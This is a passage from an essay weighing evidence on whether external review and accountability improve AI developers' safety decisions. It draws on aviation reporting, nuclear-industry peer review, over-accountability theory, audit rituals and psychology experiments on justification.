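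The tenfold increase does not show that immunity was the cause, because the FAA had already decided to waive discipline in 1975. The changes in 1976 were that NASA began running the system and the main aviation organisations recommended it to their members. An earlier FAA programme for reporting near misses, from 1968 to 1971, is better evidence that immunity affects reporting. The FAA revoked immunity after about a year, and reports fell so far that it abandoned the programme. But much of Eisenbraun's evidence is testimony to Congress from groups representing pilots and controllers, who had an interest in keeping their immunity.

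By 1979 the FAA had come to think that the waiver weakened deterrence too much, and its head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending it. According to his figures for 1976 and 1977, the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, but the waiver had prevented another 116. He said at least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to breaking a rule. John Burton, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the lost cases were lost because the FAA had failed to check with NASA within the 45 days allowed. In another 40%, he found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures.

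They settled on a narrower waiver, and a version of it is still in use. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within 10 days. The violation must also have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation in the previous five years. The FAA cannot use the report as evidence unless the report concerns a crime or an accident, but the agency can investigate what it learns from other sources.

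NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is often cited as a success for systems without blame, but it also relies on the threat of punishment. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, explains that pilots often file reports to qualify for a waiver of penalties. The waiver gives them a reason to report only because the FAA can still punish pilots who don't.

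A similar offer would be less likely to persuade an AI company. A pilot who reports an honest mistake can usually keep flying, but a developer that reports a dangerous flaw may have to delay a valuable product, and waiving a fine would not make up for that. The company's employees may also fear their employer more than they fear a regulator.

### Private grades in the nuclear industry

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. INPO has no legal authority over the companies and does not publish its reports on their plants, so at first sight it is strong evidence that private review works without threats.

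According to the oil spill commission, an INPO inspection team had about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies just for that inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two more on site, where they examined everything from maintenance to how operators handled a simulated emergency. INPO passed on lessons to the rest of the industry without naming the plant, and visiting inspectors could take good ideas back to their own plants.

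INPO officials told the GAO that publishing the reports would make people less open with inspectors. They also predicted that a company facing public criticism would focus on meeting legal requirements rather than exceeding them. Both predictions are reasonable, but they came from an organisation defending its own secrecy, and the GAO did not test them.

INPO keeps its findings from the public but shares them with the people whose opinions matter most to a plant's managers. At a yearly conference, INPO's president would take the chief executives of all 26 power companies into a private room and reveal every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. The chief executive responsible for a plant with a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Jim von Suskil, who oversaw nuclear operations at NRG Energy, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that the executives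 "are really challenged by their peers" about their decisions and results. At the conference dinner, INPO publicly congratulated only the plants with the top grade.

Plants with better grades also paid lower premiums to the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The insurer expected its customers to belong to INPO, and a company that left would probably have lost its cover. Accounts differ on how the insurer knew which plants INPO was worried about. The GAO reported in 1991 that the insurer received INPO's reports, while the oil spill commission later wrote that the insurer could only look at the grades in INPO's office.

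INPO had a regulator behind it, the NRC, which could close a plant. The NRC's inspectors had to read INPO's report on each plant, although they could not keep a copy or base regulatory action on it. INPO also told the NRC about serious problems it found.

From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep on the job. Dissatisfied with the response of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, INPO sent letters and arranged more inspections and meetings. The problems continued until the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan for restarting it, a panel convened by INPO condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. The oil spill commission describes this as the moment when the industry learned that INPO had real power. Years of private criticism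 had not fixed the plant's problems, but INPO's expert judgement helped the NRC see that the company's recovery plan was inadequate.

The industry's safety record improved after INPO began work. Emergency shutdowns became much less common, and the commission reports a sixfold fall in a measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the NRC and insurers were inspecting the same plants and, unlike in field trials of audits and inspections, there was no comparison group.

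Secrecy also had drawbacks. The GAO found about 12 occasions in two years when the NRC decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. In 1982 the NRC cut back one of its inspection programmes because INPO was doing similar work. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has criticised INPO's inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned whether an organisation paid by the industry can be impartial.

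INPO therefore provides little evidence about private review without consequences. It does show that a confidential review can have consequences if the right people see the results.

### Accountability without punishment

A better test comes from England, where the Local Government Ombudsman investigates complaints against local councils. The ombudsman can tell a council that it has treated someone badly, but cannot punish the council or force it to change. Elston and Wang compared councils that the ombudsman had notified of failures in adult care with similar councils that it had not notified. After notification, upheld complaints fell by an average of 57%, or about three a year. Leaders paid more attention to the service, tightened their control over it and spent more on its core staff.

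This counts against the claim that reviewers need penalties and fits the idea that a finding can draw busy leaders' attention to a problem they had overlooked. But Elston and Wang found no improvement on a wide range of other measures, so the councils seem to have fixed only what the ombudsman looked at. The improvement also came so quickly that managers may have acted before their leaders did, expecting them to start paying attention. Their own bosses could make their jobs harder even though the ombudsman could not punish them.

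Schillemans and Aleksovska studied this kind of motive in a conjoint experiment on the decisions of administrative leaders in Denmark (n = 761). In a conjoint experiment, people choose between hypothetical situations that differ in several ways at once, so researchers can work out which differences affect their choices. None of the situations involved punishment. The researchers considered three reasons why leaders might still respond to someone who holds them to account: outside incentives (extrinsic motivation), their own values and interest in the work (intrinsic motivation), and their relationship with that person (relational motivation).

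A combination of outside incentives and relationships best explained the leaders' decisions. This fits poorly with a simple version of either view. Leaders responded without any threat of punishment, but they still considered what others could do for them and would think of them. The experiment cannot settle whether accountability without punishment makes decisions safer, because it measured hypothetical choices and not the quality of real ones. It is also unclear how closely a Danish public official's wish to stay on good terms with a ministry resembles an AI company's relationship with a reviewer it has hired.

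Schillemans and Aleksovska argue that sanctions harm relationships and often go unused. Related studies suggest that consequences still matter. Accountable Governance, a research project that includes both researchers, describes an experiment in which public officials in the UK and the Netherlands faced competing demands from several bodies. The consequences they expected had the strongest effect on which demand they put first. In a survey of the heads of public agencies in seven countries, those who thought rewards or sanctions were more likely also felt more accountable to central government and saw the relationship as legitimate. The survey cannot show which came first, but it suggests that the possibility of sanctions does not always harm a relationship.

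### Persuasion first, penalties in reserve

Many regulators try to combine the two approaches. Elston and Wang trace one version to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who argued in 1992 that a regulator should be a "benign big gun", with credible and severe sanctions that it uses sparingly. Such a regulator starts with advice and persuasion, and moves to harsher measures only if these fail.

A reviewer often cannot tell at first whether a developer is mistaken or dishonest, but the developer's response to a private finding can help show which. A sincere developer will probably fix the problem once it understands the finding, with little trouble for anyone. If the developer refuses without a good reason, or promises a fix and never delivers it, the reviewer has grounds to escalate.

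For example, a reviewer might notice that a developer has not tested whether outsiders could remove a model's safeguards. The reviewer would first ask about it privately. If the developer did nothing, the reviewer could send the board a written finding with a deadline, and then publish it. Finally, a regulator could fine the developer or block the release. Only a government can take that last step, but an outside reviewer can take the earlier ones if its contract allows them.

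INPO already works a little like this. In Gallier's (2026) interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*, an INPO executive says that it sorts plants into four levels of monitoring. Just under 70% are at the lowest level, and INPO wants to raise this to 90% by 2030. When it finds a serious gap, it documents the causes and works with the plant to close it. Closer monitoring is a mild penalty, but a struggling plant also needs it.

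Penalties can be set so that reporting a fault is cheaper than hiding it. Suppose a developer pays 5 for a fault that it reports and 40 for one that it hides. With a 25% chance of discovery, hiding the fault would cost 10 on average. The lower penalty should not cover deliberate overstatement, because a developer could then gain 10 from an early release, confess afterwards and pay only 5. The FAA similarly refuses to waive penalties for deliberate violations.

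Gradual escalation has two weaknesses. If the regulator hardly ever reaches the final step, companies will learn to ignore the earlier ones. Escalating also takes time, which a company can use to its advantage. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's patience left the plant without the extra pump when its feedwater system failed. Delay would be even more dangerous with a model like gpt-oss, since a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. The reviewer and regulator would need to finish every step before such a release, or be able to go straight to blocking it.

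## The view that review changes little or makes decisions worse

Sceptics doubt that reviewers' questions and penalties reliably push developers towards better safety decisions. They argue that reviewers can reward the wrong choice, that reviews turn into paperwork, that a favourable review creates false confidence, and that preparing for a review takes time away from safety work. These arguments are independent, so refuting one does not refute the others.

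### When a reviewer rewards the wrong choice

The law professors Gersen and Stephenson (2014) argue in *Over-Accountability* that accountability can make a well-meaning person decide worse even when everyone involved is rational. They were writing about governments, where voters oversee politicians and presidents oversee agencies. An overseer often knows less than the decision maker about which option is best, and is unsure whether the decision maker is competent and honest. The overseer therefore judges the decision maker partly by the choice itself, so the decision maker may pick the option that makes the best impression even when another would be better.

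Suppose an AI developer has to choose between two safety tests, A and B, for each of its models. The developer has studied the models and knows which test each one needs. A reviewer believes A is always the right test, but 30% of the models need B. The developer runs A on those models anyway, because the reviewer gives it a good grade for doing so. Without the review, it would have run the right test every time.

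A reviewer who grades like this may have good reasons. Suppose B is also cheaper, and half of all developers are corner-cutters that always run it. If every sincere developer ran the right test, all the developers that ran A would be sincere, but only 23% of those that ran B would be. A reviewer who cannot tell which test a model needs would then be right to distrust developers that ran B. Sincere developers that care enough about their reputation will therefore always run A, and the share of all developers running the right test falls from 65% to 50%. The review makes current decisions worse, though it also reveals who the corner-cutters are, which could help with later decisions.

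The harm from over-accountability depends on what the developer would do without review. If carelessness or commercial pressure led it to choose the right test only half the time, a reviewer who insisted on test A would raise that to 70%. Over-accountability is a problem when developers know more than their reviewers and would act on that knowledge if left alone, so people who trust AI companies less have less reason to worry about it.

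People can be reluctant to correct a mistake for the same reason. In one of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, an agency privatises a public service because early evidence suggests a 73% chance that this is the better policy. Equally good evidence against privatisation then lowers the chance to 40%. The agency should reverse its decision, but it may persist because a reversal would make it look incompetent, since a real expert would have been right the first time. A developer that finds a flaw in a testing method it has already published faces a similar temptation. Seidenfeld's laboratory evidence on defensiveness supports the same conclusion.

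Concern for reputation can also encourage dramatic action that isn't needed. Gersen and Stephenson imagine a prime minister who should follow routine policy 80% of the time, with exceptions that only an expert can recognise. If everyone acted sensibly, a prime minister who took emergency action would have to be an expert, while one who followed routine would have only a 44% chance of being one. Some non-experts will therefore declare emergencies to look like experts. An AI developer might similarly announce a striking precaution that does little for safety.

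These examples show that accountability can backfire, but their numbers are invented, so they are not evidence of how often it does. Gersen and Stephenson offer one possible real case from American states that elect their judges, where studies have found that judges give harsher sentences as an election approaches. This fits the theory, but Gersen and Stephenson say they cannot tell whether the sentences before elections are too harsh or the usual ones too lenient.

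### Remedies for over-accountability

The most obvious remedy is less accountability. Gersen and Stephenson suggest giving some decisions to people who have less reason to worry about their reputations, or judging decision makers less often. They also suggest hiding the decision while revealing more about its results. For example, a reviewer could ignore which test a developer chose and judge how its models turned out. Judging by results would not work well for catastrophic risks, because the results that matter almost never occur. Revealing only short-term results can make the problem worse, because the decision maker then concentrates on those.

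Another option is a second opinion from someone who gains nothing from either verdict and cannot block the decision. In the two-test example, suppose a second reviewer judges whether the chosen test suited the model, and is right 80% of the time. If this reviewer endorses a developer's choice of B, the chance that the developer is sincere rises from 23% to 39%. Choosing B still counts against the developer, but less than it would without the endorsement.

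This is also the best reply to the argument. AI developers already want to impress investors, customers and the public, most of whom know much less about testing than a specialist reviewer. A good reviewer can protect a developer that makes an unpopular but correct choice. The overseer in Gersen and Stephenson's main examples sees little more than the choice itself, but a developer under review can explain why B suits its model and show the evidence. The better the reviewer understands the explanation, the less reason the developer has to run A for show.

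An overseer with the power to block decisions may approve ones it doubts. Suppose a president is right 80% of the time about whether to nationalise an industry, and a court's judgement is right 60% of the time. When the court disagrees, there is still a 73% chance that the president is right, so a sensible court lets the decision stand. The public then learns nothing from the court's approval, whereas a newspaper with the same information could publish its doubts. Decision makers may also take more risks if they expect someone else to stop the worst ones, which Gersen and Stephenson call the "bailout effect". A developer might propose a reckless release because it looks bold, and rely on the reviewer to refuse.

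Overseers have reputations too. In another of Gersen and Stephenson's examples, the public thinks that a decision maker and an overseer each have a 70% chance of being competent. The public's estimate for each falls to about 40% if they disagree, because at least one must be less competent, and rises to about 78% if they agree. A reviewer who cares about looking competent therefore has a reason to agree with the developer, even with no money at stake.

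### Review as a ritual

Sceptics also argue that review often has no effect on decisions. In *The Audit Society*, Michael Power describes the rapid growth of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He subtitled the book "Rituals of Verification". An audit becomes a ritual when people carry it out because others expect it, whether or not anyone learns anything. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), which proposes a system of AI audits for the European Union, notes that researchers have seen this in financial auditing, where the process can become "ceremonial".

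This could happen to safety cases. A developer might write the first one with great care, and the reviewers accept it. For the next model, a busy team copies the document and updates the scores. The reviewers compare it with the previous version and find nothing missing. After a few rounds, the reviewers still accept the document, but nobody has asked whether the original argument applies to a much more capable model. The safety case for Britain's Nimrod aircraft became a notorious example of such paperwork after a fire aboard one of the planes killed 14 people.

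A badly written standard can produce the same result without anyone breaking a rule. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines a standard for auditing software that analyses mixtures of DNA from several people. Its wording allows audits that arguably comply but do not achieve what its creators wanted. The paper also cites studies of a New York City law on AI hiring tools, which found that an audit could meet the law's requirements without fully checking for bias.

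Power's position is more moderate than his subtitle suggests. In an article for The Independent in the 1990s, he wrote that audits were necessary, and often needed to be very demanding, because organisations without strict external oversight tend towards fraud and waste. He objected to the spread of one narrow kind of audit that was displacing other kinds of accountability. Many supporters of reviewing AI developers would agree with this criticism of badly designed review.

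Some outside audits of AI have also led to real changes. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes the Gender Shades study, in which the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used a diverse set of faces to test commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The study exposed biases in products from companies such as IBM and Microsoft and led to fairer systems. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the British data regulator's fine against TikTok for misusing children's data.

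These examples show that AI audits are not always rituals, but they are only weak evidence about safety cases. Anyone with suitable photographs could repeat the Gender Shades test, and the companies could check whether a fix had worked. Nobody can check an argument about an unprecedented catastrophe so directly. The audits also didn't depend on the company's goodwill, because Buolamwini and Gebru worked independently and the regulator had legal powers.

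### False assurance

A review that doesn't change a developer's work may still change what people believe about that work. *Can AI be Accountable?* and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* both discuss "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to a system that does not deserve it. Companies can audit wash deliberately, but an honest company can also fool itself.

Suppose a developer thinks a model has a 12% chance of being unsafe. With the losses used earlier (100 for releasing an unsafe model and 10 for withholding a safe one), it should withhold any model whose chance of being unsafe is above about 9%, so it would withhold this one. Now suppose a reviewer who flags 60% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones raises no objection. The chance that the model is unsafe falls to 5.7%, and the developer can reasonably release it.

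If the reviewer catches only 15% of unsafe models, the same favourable verdict lowers the chance that the model is unsafe only to 11.4%. A developer that treats the two verdicts as equally reassuring will release the model, with an expected loss of 11.4, compared with 8.9 from withholding it. Without any review, the developer would have made the better choice and withheld the model.

Announcements of a review are easy to misread because they rarely indicate how many problems the reviewer would have been likely to catch, and they may not make clear what the reviewer assessed. METR's review of gpt-oss, for example, did not cover the decision to release the weights. A reader who learned only that outside experts had reviewed the model could easily assume they had approved its release.

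*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that companies can influence an audit by choosing what to disclose. This is easier in AI than in other fields because the standards are unclear and auditors apply different tools to different developers. An audit may also omit important tests, or the auditors may lack the computing power and expertise to run them.

Supporters of review reply that people will form beliefs about AI companies anyway. Brundage and colleagues accept that third-party assessments based on very limited information are an unreliable signal, but they say the same of the apparent trustworthiness of a company's leaders. Without better audits, the public has to rely on such signals or take companies at their word. Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of assurance so that people can see how thorough an audit was, with a higher level for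 the leading developers than for the rest.

Such labels would help careful readers, but an executive who wants to release a model may still ignore them. The danger is greatest when a decision is close and the review is shallow. A reviewer can reduce it by stating prominently which questions the review did not cover and which serious problems it could have missed. These statements are more useful if the developer cannot edit them.

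### Time and attention taken from safety work

Even an accurate review can do harm if it takes too much staff time away from safety work. The people who can best explain a model's risks to a reviewer are often the people who know how to reduce them. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who caught 20% of unsafe models saved only 0.05 per model. Suppose that the staff who prepared for this review would otherwise have cut the chance of an unsafe model from 5% to 4.9%. That would have saved 0.1 per model, so the review would do more harm than good.

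Review can also change what staff choose to work on. A reviewer can easily check whether a company has run a test or written a procedure, but checking whether researchers have thought carefully about a danger nobody has measured is much harder. If only the work that is easy to check earns credit, staff will do more of it. In a 2024 essay looking back on his book, Power proposes that the audit trail, the record that lets someone check work later, helps to shape the organisation that produces it.

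Earlier versions of Anthropic's safety policy set danger thresholds for its models and listed the safeguards each threshold required. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's, thinks some of these requirements distorted the company's safety work.

Karnofsky's main example is a requirement to protect future models against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing this protection within two years. He saw no plausible way to achieve it in that time without something like a pause in development, possibly for years. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

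The requirement also put pressure on the company's risk assessments. If Anthropic had concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, its policy would have required it to slow down or pause while its competitors continued. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were still below the threshold, although he does not think the company's judgements were unreasonable. Developers have a similar incentive to hide a fault when the penalty for reporting it is too high.

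Even achievable requirements had mixed effects. Anthropic put a lot of work into limiting how much data could leave its systems, to make a model's weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks.

However, he credits the policy with a partial success. It led Anthropic to make some of its models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This took cooperation from many departments with other priorities, and he doubts it would have happened without something like the policy. He concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

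Karnofsky had reason to emphasise the old policy's costs, because he was defending a new version that dropped the implied commitment to pause. But he was criticising an approach he had helped create, and he accepted part of the blame. His account concerns requirements Anthropic set for itself, so it is only indirect evidence about external review. It suggests that a reviewer who enforced a rigid list of safeguards could cause similar distortions.

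He welcomes external review and thinks it could have a very large effect, although he considers it experimental. He also found that writing for outsiders could be useful in itself. When Anthropic prepared a public report on its safeguards, staff had to gather information from across the company, which helped them see where its defences were weakest. Later, when someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next report. This is the best reply to the complaint about paperwork, because preparing for a review can also be safety work if the questions are good.

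There is still a risk that demands for review will keep growing. In *Loss of Balance?*, Flinders (2023) revisits his argument that too much accountability can be as bad for democracy as too little, because aggressive scrutiny makes officials defensive and unwilling to take risks. Caution is less of a drawback when the risk is releasing a dangerous model, but defensiveness could stop a developer's staff from writing down their doubts.

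Flinders also reports two replies to his argument. The psychologist Philip Tetlock agreed that accountability can become excessive, but doubted that appeals for balance would help, because people who demand tighter checks bear little of the burden and anyone who objects seems to have something to hide. The political scientist Yannis Papadopoulos thought the bigger problem was too little monitoring in many areas, or monitoring without democratic legitimacy. His point applies well to AI developers, because most of their safety decisions still receive no formal external review.

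### Evidence that would count against the sceptics

The most direct evidence against this view would be a series of reviews that changed important decisions. A developer could record its release plans and intended safeguards before each review, so that outsiders could see what changed afterwards. If reviewers' findings regularly led to delays or stronger safeguards, the process would be hard to call a ritual. But the concern about false assurance would remain if shallow reviews also led the same developers to release models they would otherwise have withheld.

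Researchers could test reviewers by planting errors in realistic safety cases and counting how many the reviewers find. A high catch rate would show that a favourable review deserves some confidence. A low rate would support the sceptics, especially if readers of the reviews assumed the rate was high.

A developer's staff could check for over-accountability by privately recording which test they think is best before they learn what the reviewer expects. The sceptics' case would be weaker if staff then ran that test even when the reviewer favoured another, and if reviewers gave them credit for explaining why.

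The harm to safety work is harder to measure, because time sheets don't record whether an hour of preparation was useful. It would be better to compare similar teams with and without an upcoming review. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if the reviewed teams fixed a larger number of serious problems overall, including problems the reviewer had not asked about. The English councils described earlier showed no such wider improvement.

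## What experiments show about people who must justify their decisions

Psychologists have tested for about half a century whether people judge better when they expect to justify their decisions. In a typical experiment, everyone does the same task, but researchers tell a randomly chosen group that they will have to explain their answers to someone. Random assignment avoids a problem with studying AI developers, which is that they mostly choose whether to accept review, and the careful ones may be more willing to accept it. But people in experiments usually have little at stake.

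The best-known review of this research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability* by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock (1999), found that accountability can reduce biases, have no effect on them or make them worse, depending on the kind of accountability, the setting and the task. *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education* (Gill, Lerner and Meosky, 2016) lists four things that the review found can make people feel accountable: someone is watching them, others can trace their actions to them, they will have to give reasons, or consequences will depend on how well they do. The reasoning view of external review relies mainly on having to give reasons, and the deterrence view relies on the consequences. Many experiments combine several of the four, so a good result does not always show which one was responsible.

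### How people respond to having to explain themselves

Accountability can make people more careful. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, 72 people read evidence about a murder suspect. Those who did not expect to justify their conclusions gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to do so avoided this mistake, but those who learned it only afterwards did not.

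Being more careful does not prevent every mistake. Someone who doesn't know that a test is unreliable will not find out by thinking harder about its result. Accountability will probably have no effect in such a case unless it leads the person to look for new information or ask for help.

People also respond differently if they know what their audience thinks or have already taken a position. In 1989 Tetlock and two colleagues asked people for their thoughts on controversial issues. Those who expected to explain their views to someone whose opinions they didn't know considered more sides of the question, if they had not yet committed themselves. Those who knew the other person's opinions shifted their own views towards them. Those who had already stated a position put most of their effort into defending it.

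Defensive justification is easy to mistake for careful work. A team that has already announced a release date may answer each objection to its safety case without asking whether the objection is right. The safety case gets longer and has more references, but the team has found no new problems.

Professionals also try to please a known audience. *Do the Right Thing* (Brown, 1999) describes a simulated meeting with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable. An AI developer whose reviewer is known to worry about biological weapons might similarly write a thorough chapter on biology and a thin one on cyberattacks.

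Accountability can also worsen the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information weakens the influence of relevant information. Suppose a model completes 18 of the 20 steps in a simulated cyberattack. The result is just as alarming if the file also says that the model is polite and writes good poetry, but people tend to judge more mildly after reading such details. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite evidence that accountability makes people more easily distracted by weak clues. People who expect to be questioned about everything in a file have a reason to use all of it. Reviewers also have to justify their conclusions, so a safety case padded with irrelevant details could mislead conscientious reviewers more than lazy ones.

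Tetlock and Mellers, who were advising American intelligence agencies, list mixed effects of accountability. Accountable people pay more attention to evidence against their theories, but they can also become more defensive and more averse to risk and ambiguity. Extra caution may be welcome when a developer is deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but being more cautious about everything doesn't make the developer better at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

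Finally, people may resist explaining their decisions if they consider the demand illegitimate. Many American teachers distrust statistical estimates of how much they have helped their pupils to improve. Gill and colleagues point out that this distrust could stop even fair estimates from improving teaching. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) criticise earlier experiments for overlooking what a form of accountability signals about the relationship between the reviewer and the person under review. For example, people asked to document every step may take the request as help or as an accusation, depending on who the reviewer is.

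### Does explaining the process make people more accurate?

Process accountability seems well suited to safety decisions because a reviewer can question a developer's method long before anyone knows the outcome. But the evidence that it makes people more accurate is weaker than its popularity suggests.

In 1996 Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates published two experiments in which people estimated probabilities about other people's attitudes. They compared process accountability with outcome accountability and with no accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) recount in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* that process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in either experiment. It improved calibration in the first, so things people rated 70% likely turned out to be true closer to 70% of the time. In the second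 it improved discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to things that turn out to be true than to things that don't. People who had to justify their process also used irrelevant information more often.

Better calibration alone would help an AI developer, because one sign of a good safety decision is that the developer's stated confidence matches the evidence. But a developer can be well calibrated and still be unable to tell which models to withhold. If 5% of models are unsafe, for example, a developer that gives every model a 5% chance of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated.

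de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011), in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, found that the benefit depends on the task. In three studies, people made predictions from several clues. One of these studies, which had groups of 43 and 44 people, asked them to predict the popularity of phones. In the simple tasks, each clue added a fixed amount to the right answer. In the complex tasks, the effect of one clue depended on the others. People accountable for their process did better than people accountable for their results on the simple tasks, but not on the complex ones.

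De Langhe and colleagues attribute this to people solving the two kinds of task differently. On a simple task, people can work out how much each clue matters, and process accountability improves this analysis. On a complex task, they rely more on comparing a new case with ones they remember, which process accountability does not change. Judging whether an AI model is safe looks more like a complex task, because a weak safeguard may hardly matter in a model with few dangerous abilities but could be disastrous in a more capable one.

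Hoffmann and colleagues then compared process accountability with no accountability and found no benefit, even on a simple task. Participants learned to use the legs, antennae, wings and spots of imaginary bugs to estimate how poisonous the bugs were. Everyone made 250 practice estimates and saw the right answer after each one. On 20 of these, chosen at random, the accountable group had to explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it.

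The first experiment, with 144 people, used a complex rule. In the final test, the average error was 6.2 points on a 50-point scale for people who had justified their estimates and 5.5 for people who had not, a difference too small to show that justification did harm. The second experiment, with 110 people, used a simple rule, and the corresponding errors were 6.2 and 5.8. Those results were about 11 times as likely if justification had no benefit as if it improved accuracy.

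Justifying an estimate made people slightly less confident in it, but those who gave better explanations were not noticeably more accurate. This is a reason not to judge a safety case by how well it reads. Unlike an explanation of a guess about a bug, though, a safety case contains evidence that a reviewer can check.

These experiments may underestimate the effect of accountability. Everyone earned money for accurate estimates, so even the comparison group had a reason to try hard. And writing a few explanations is much less demanding than an interview with an expert. Hoffmann and colleagues also suggest that process accountability may have looked good in the earlier studies because outcome accountability made the other group perform worse.

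### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments took a single session, and the researchers already knew the right answers. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, studied 1,850 people who, from August 2014 to June 2015, made forecasts about world events. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, sponsored the tournament. The 137 questions included whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before 1 June 2015. Forecasters gave probabilities, wrote explanations and could update their answers as often as they liked.

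Everyone received 90 minutes of training in methods that had improved forecasts in earlier years, such as checking how often similar events had happened before. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned people to one of three groups. The first was held accountable only for accuracy. The second was held accountable only for process and received a monthly score. Half of this score was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in the past, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half on other forecasters' ratings of how useful the explanations were. The third group was held accountable equally for accuracy and process.

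The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). On a question with two possible answers, giving the correct answer a 75% chance scores 0.125, and giving it a 50% chance scores 0.5. The table shows the scores for each group's average forecast.

| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) | Share of readings that changed the reader's forecast |
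|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The people accountable for accuracy made the best forecasts. Many psychologists had expected otherwise, since earlier studies had suggested that worrying about results causes stress and makes people think less flexibly. Individual forecasters in the accuracy and process groups did about equally well on the early questions, but the accuracy group did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues think that people who answered for results were freer to try new methods and keep whatever worked.

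People who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate in every group. The process group had the strongest incentive to use those methods but made the worst forecasts of the three, possibly because forecasters could raise their process score by adding links and comments that didn't make their forecasts more accurate. AI developers could similarly satisfy a reviewer's checklist without making better safety decisions.

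Process accountability was better for sharing knowledge. Readers were more likely to change their own forecasts after reading an explanation from someone accountable for process. When they did change a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. If an AI developer has to explain its reasoning, executives, reviewers and the team that tests the next model might learn more from it, even if the writers' own judgement doesn't improve.

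Chang and colleagues also report that forecasters who answered to nobody scored 0.411, compared with 0.282 for a similar group accountable for accuracy. The difference is large, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison between the three main groups, because the researchers did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random and gave it no training or feedback. A further comparison suggests that the training had little effect on scores, but the lack of feedback could explain much of the gap.

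Feedback is also the main obstacle to applying the tournament's results to AI safety. The forecasters found out about three times a month whether they had been right, whereas a developer may never learn how close a release came to catastrophe. But a developer could make some predictions that others can check soon. Before an outside team tries to bypass a model's safeguards, for example, the developer could predict how many ways the team will find in two weeks. A reviewer could keep a record of how accurate these predictions are and also question the developer's reasoning, much like the arrangement for the forecasters who answered for both.

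### Experiments with regulators and judges

In *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, Schillemans (2022) adapted the Mr Grey experiment for people whose job is to judge others. The 248 participants were 86 students, 77 professional regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals, all taking courses in the Netherlands. They read 18 pieces of information about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, half of which suggested that its chief executive had mismanaged it. They had limited time and could not take notes. They then estimated how likely mismanagement was and gave their reasons.

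Both the students and the regulators were harsher on the chief executive if they read the incriminating evidence last, and this bias was slightly stronger among the regulators. But almost half of the regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students.

Telling these two groups that someone would assess their judgement had no measurable effect, apparently because some people missed or ignored the message. Schillemans made the accountability much harder to overlook for the judges and legal professionals. Those who expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors in the same workshop recalled more arguments correctly and made fewer mistakes, but they were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other instead of just listing them. Schillemans also reports that accountability made decisions take longer and prevented the order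 of the evidence from biasing judgements, but the main text gives no figures for either effect.

This is some of the most relevant evidence for AI review, because the participants were experienced and the only penalty was losing face in front of people they respected. It also shows that a review will not change how people think if they don't notice it. A developer's executives may know an agreement with a reviewer well, while the researchers who run the tests have barely heard of it. But the benefit Schillemans found was better memory for the facts of a case, which a developer's staff can look up.

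### What the combined evidence shows

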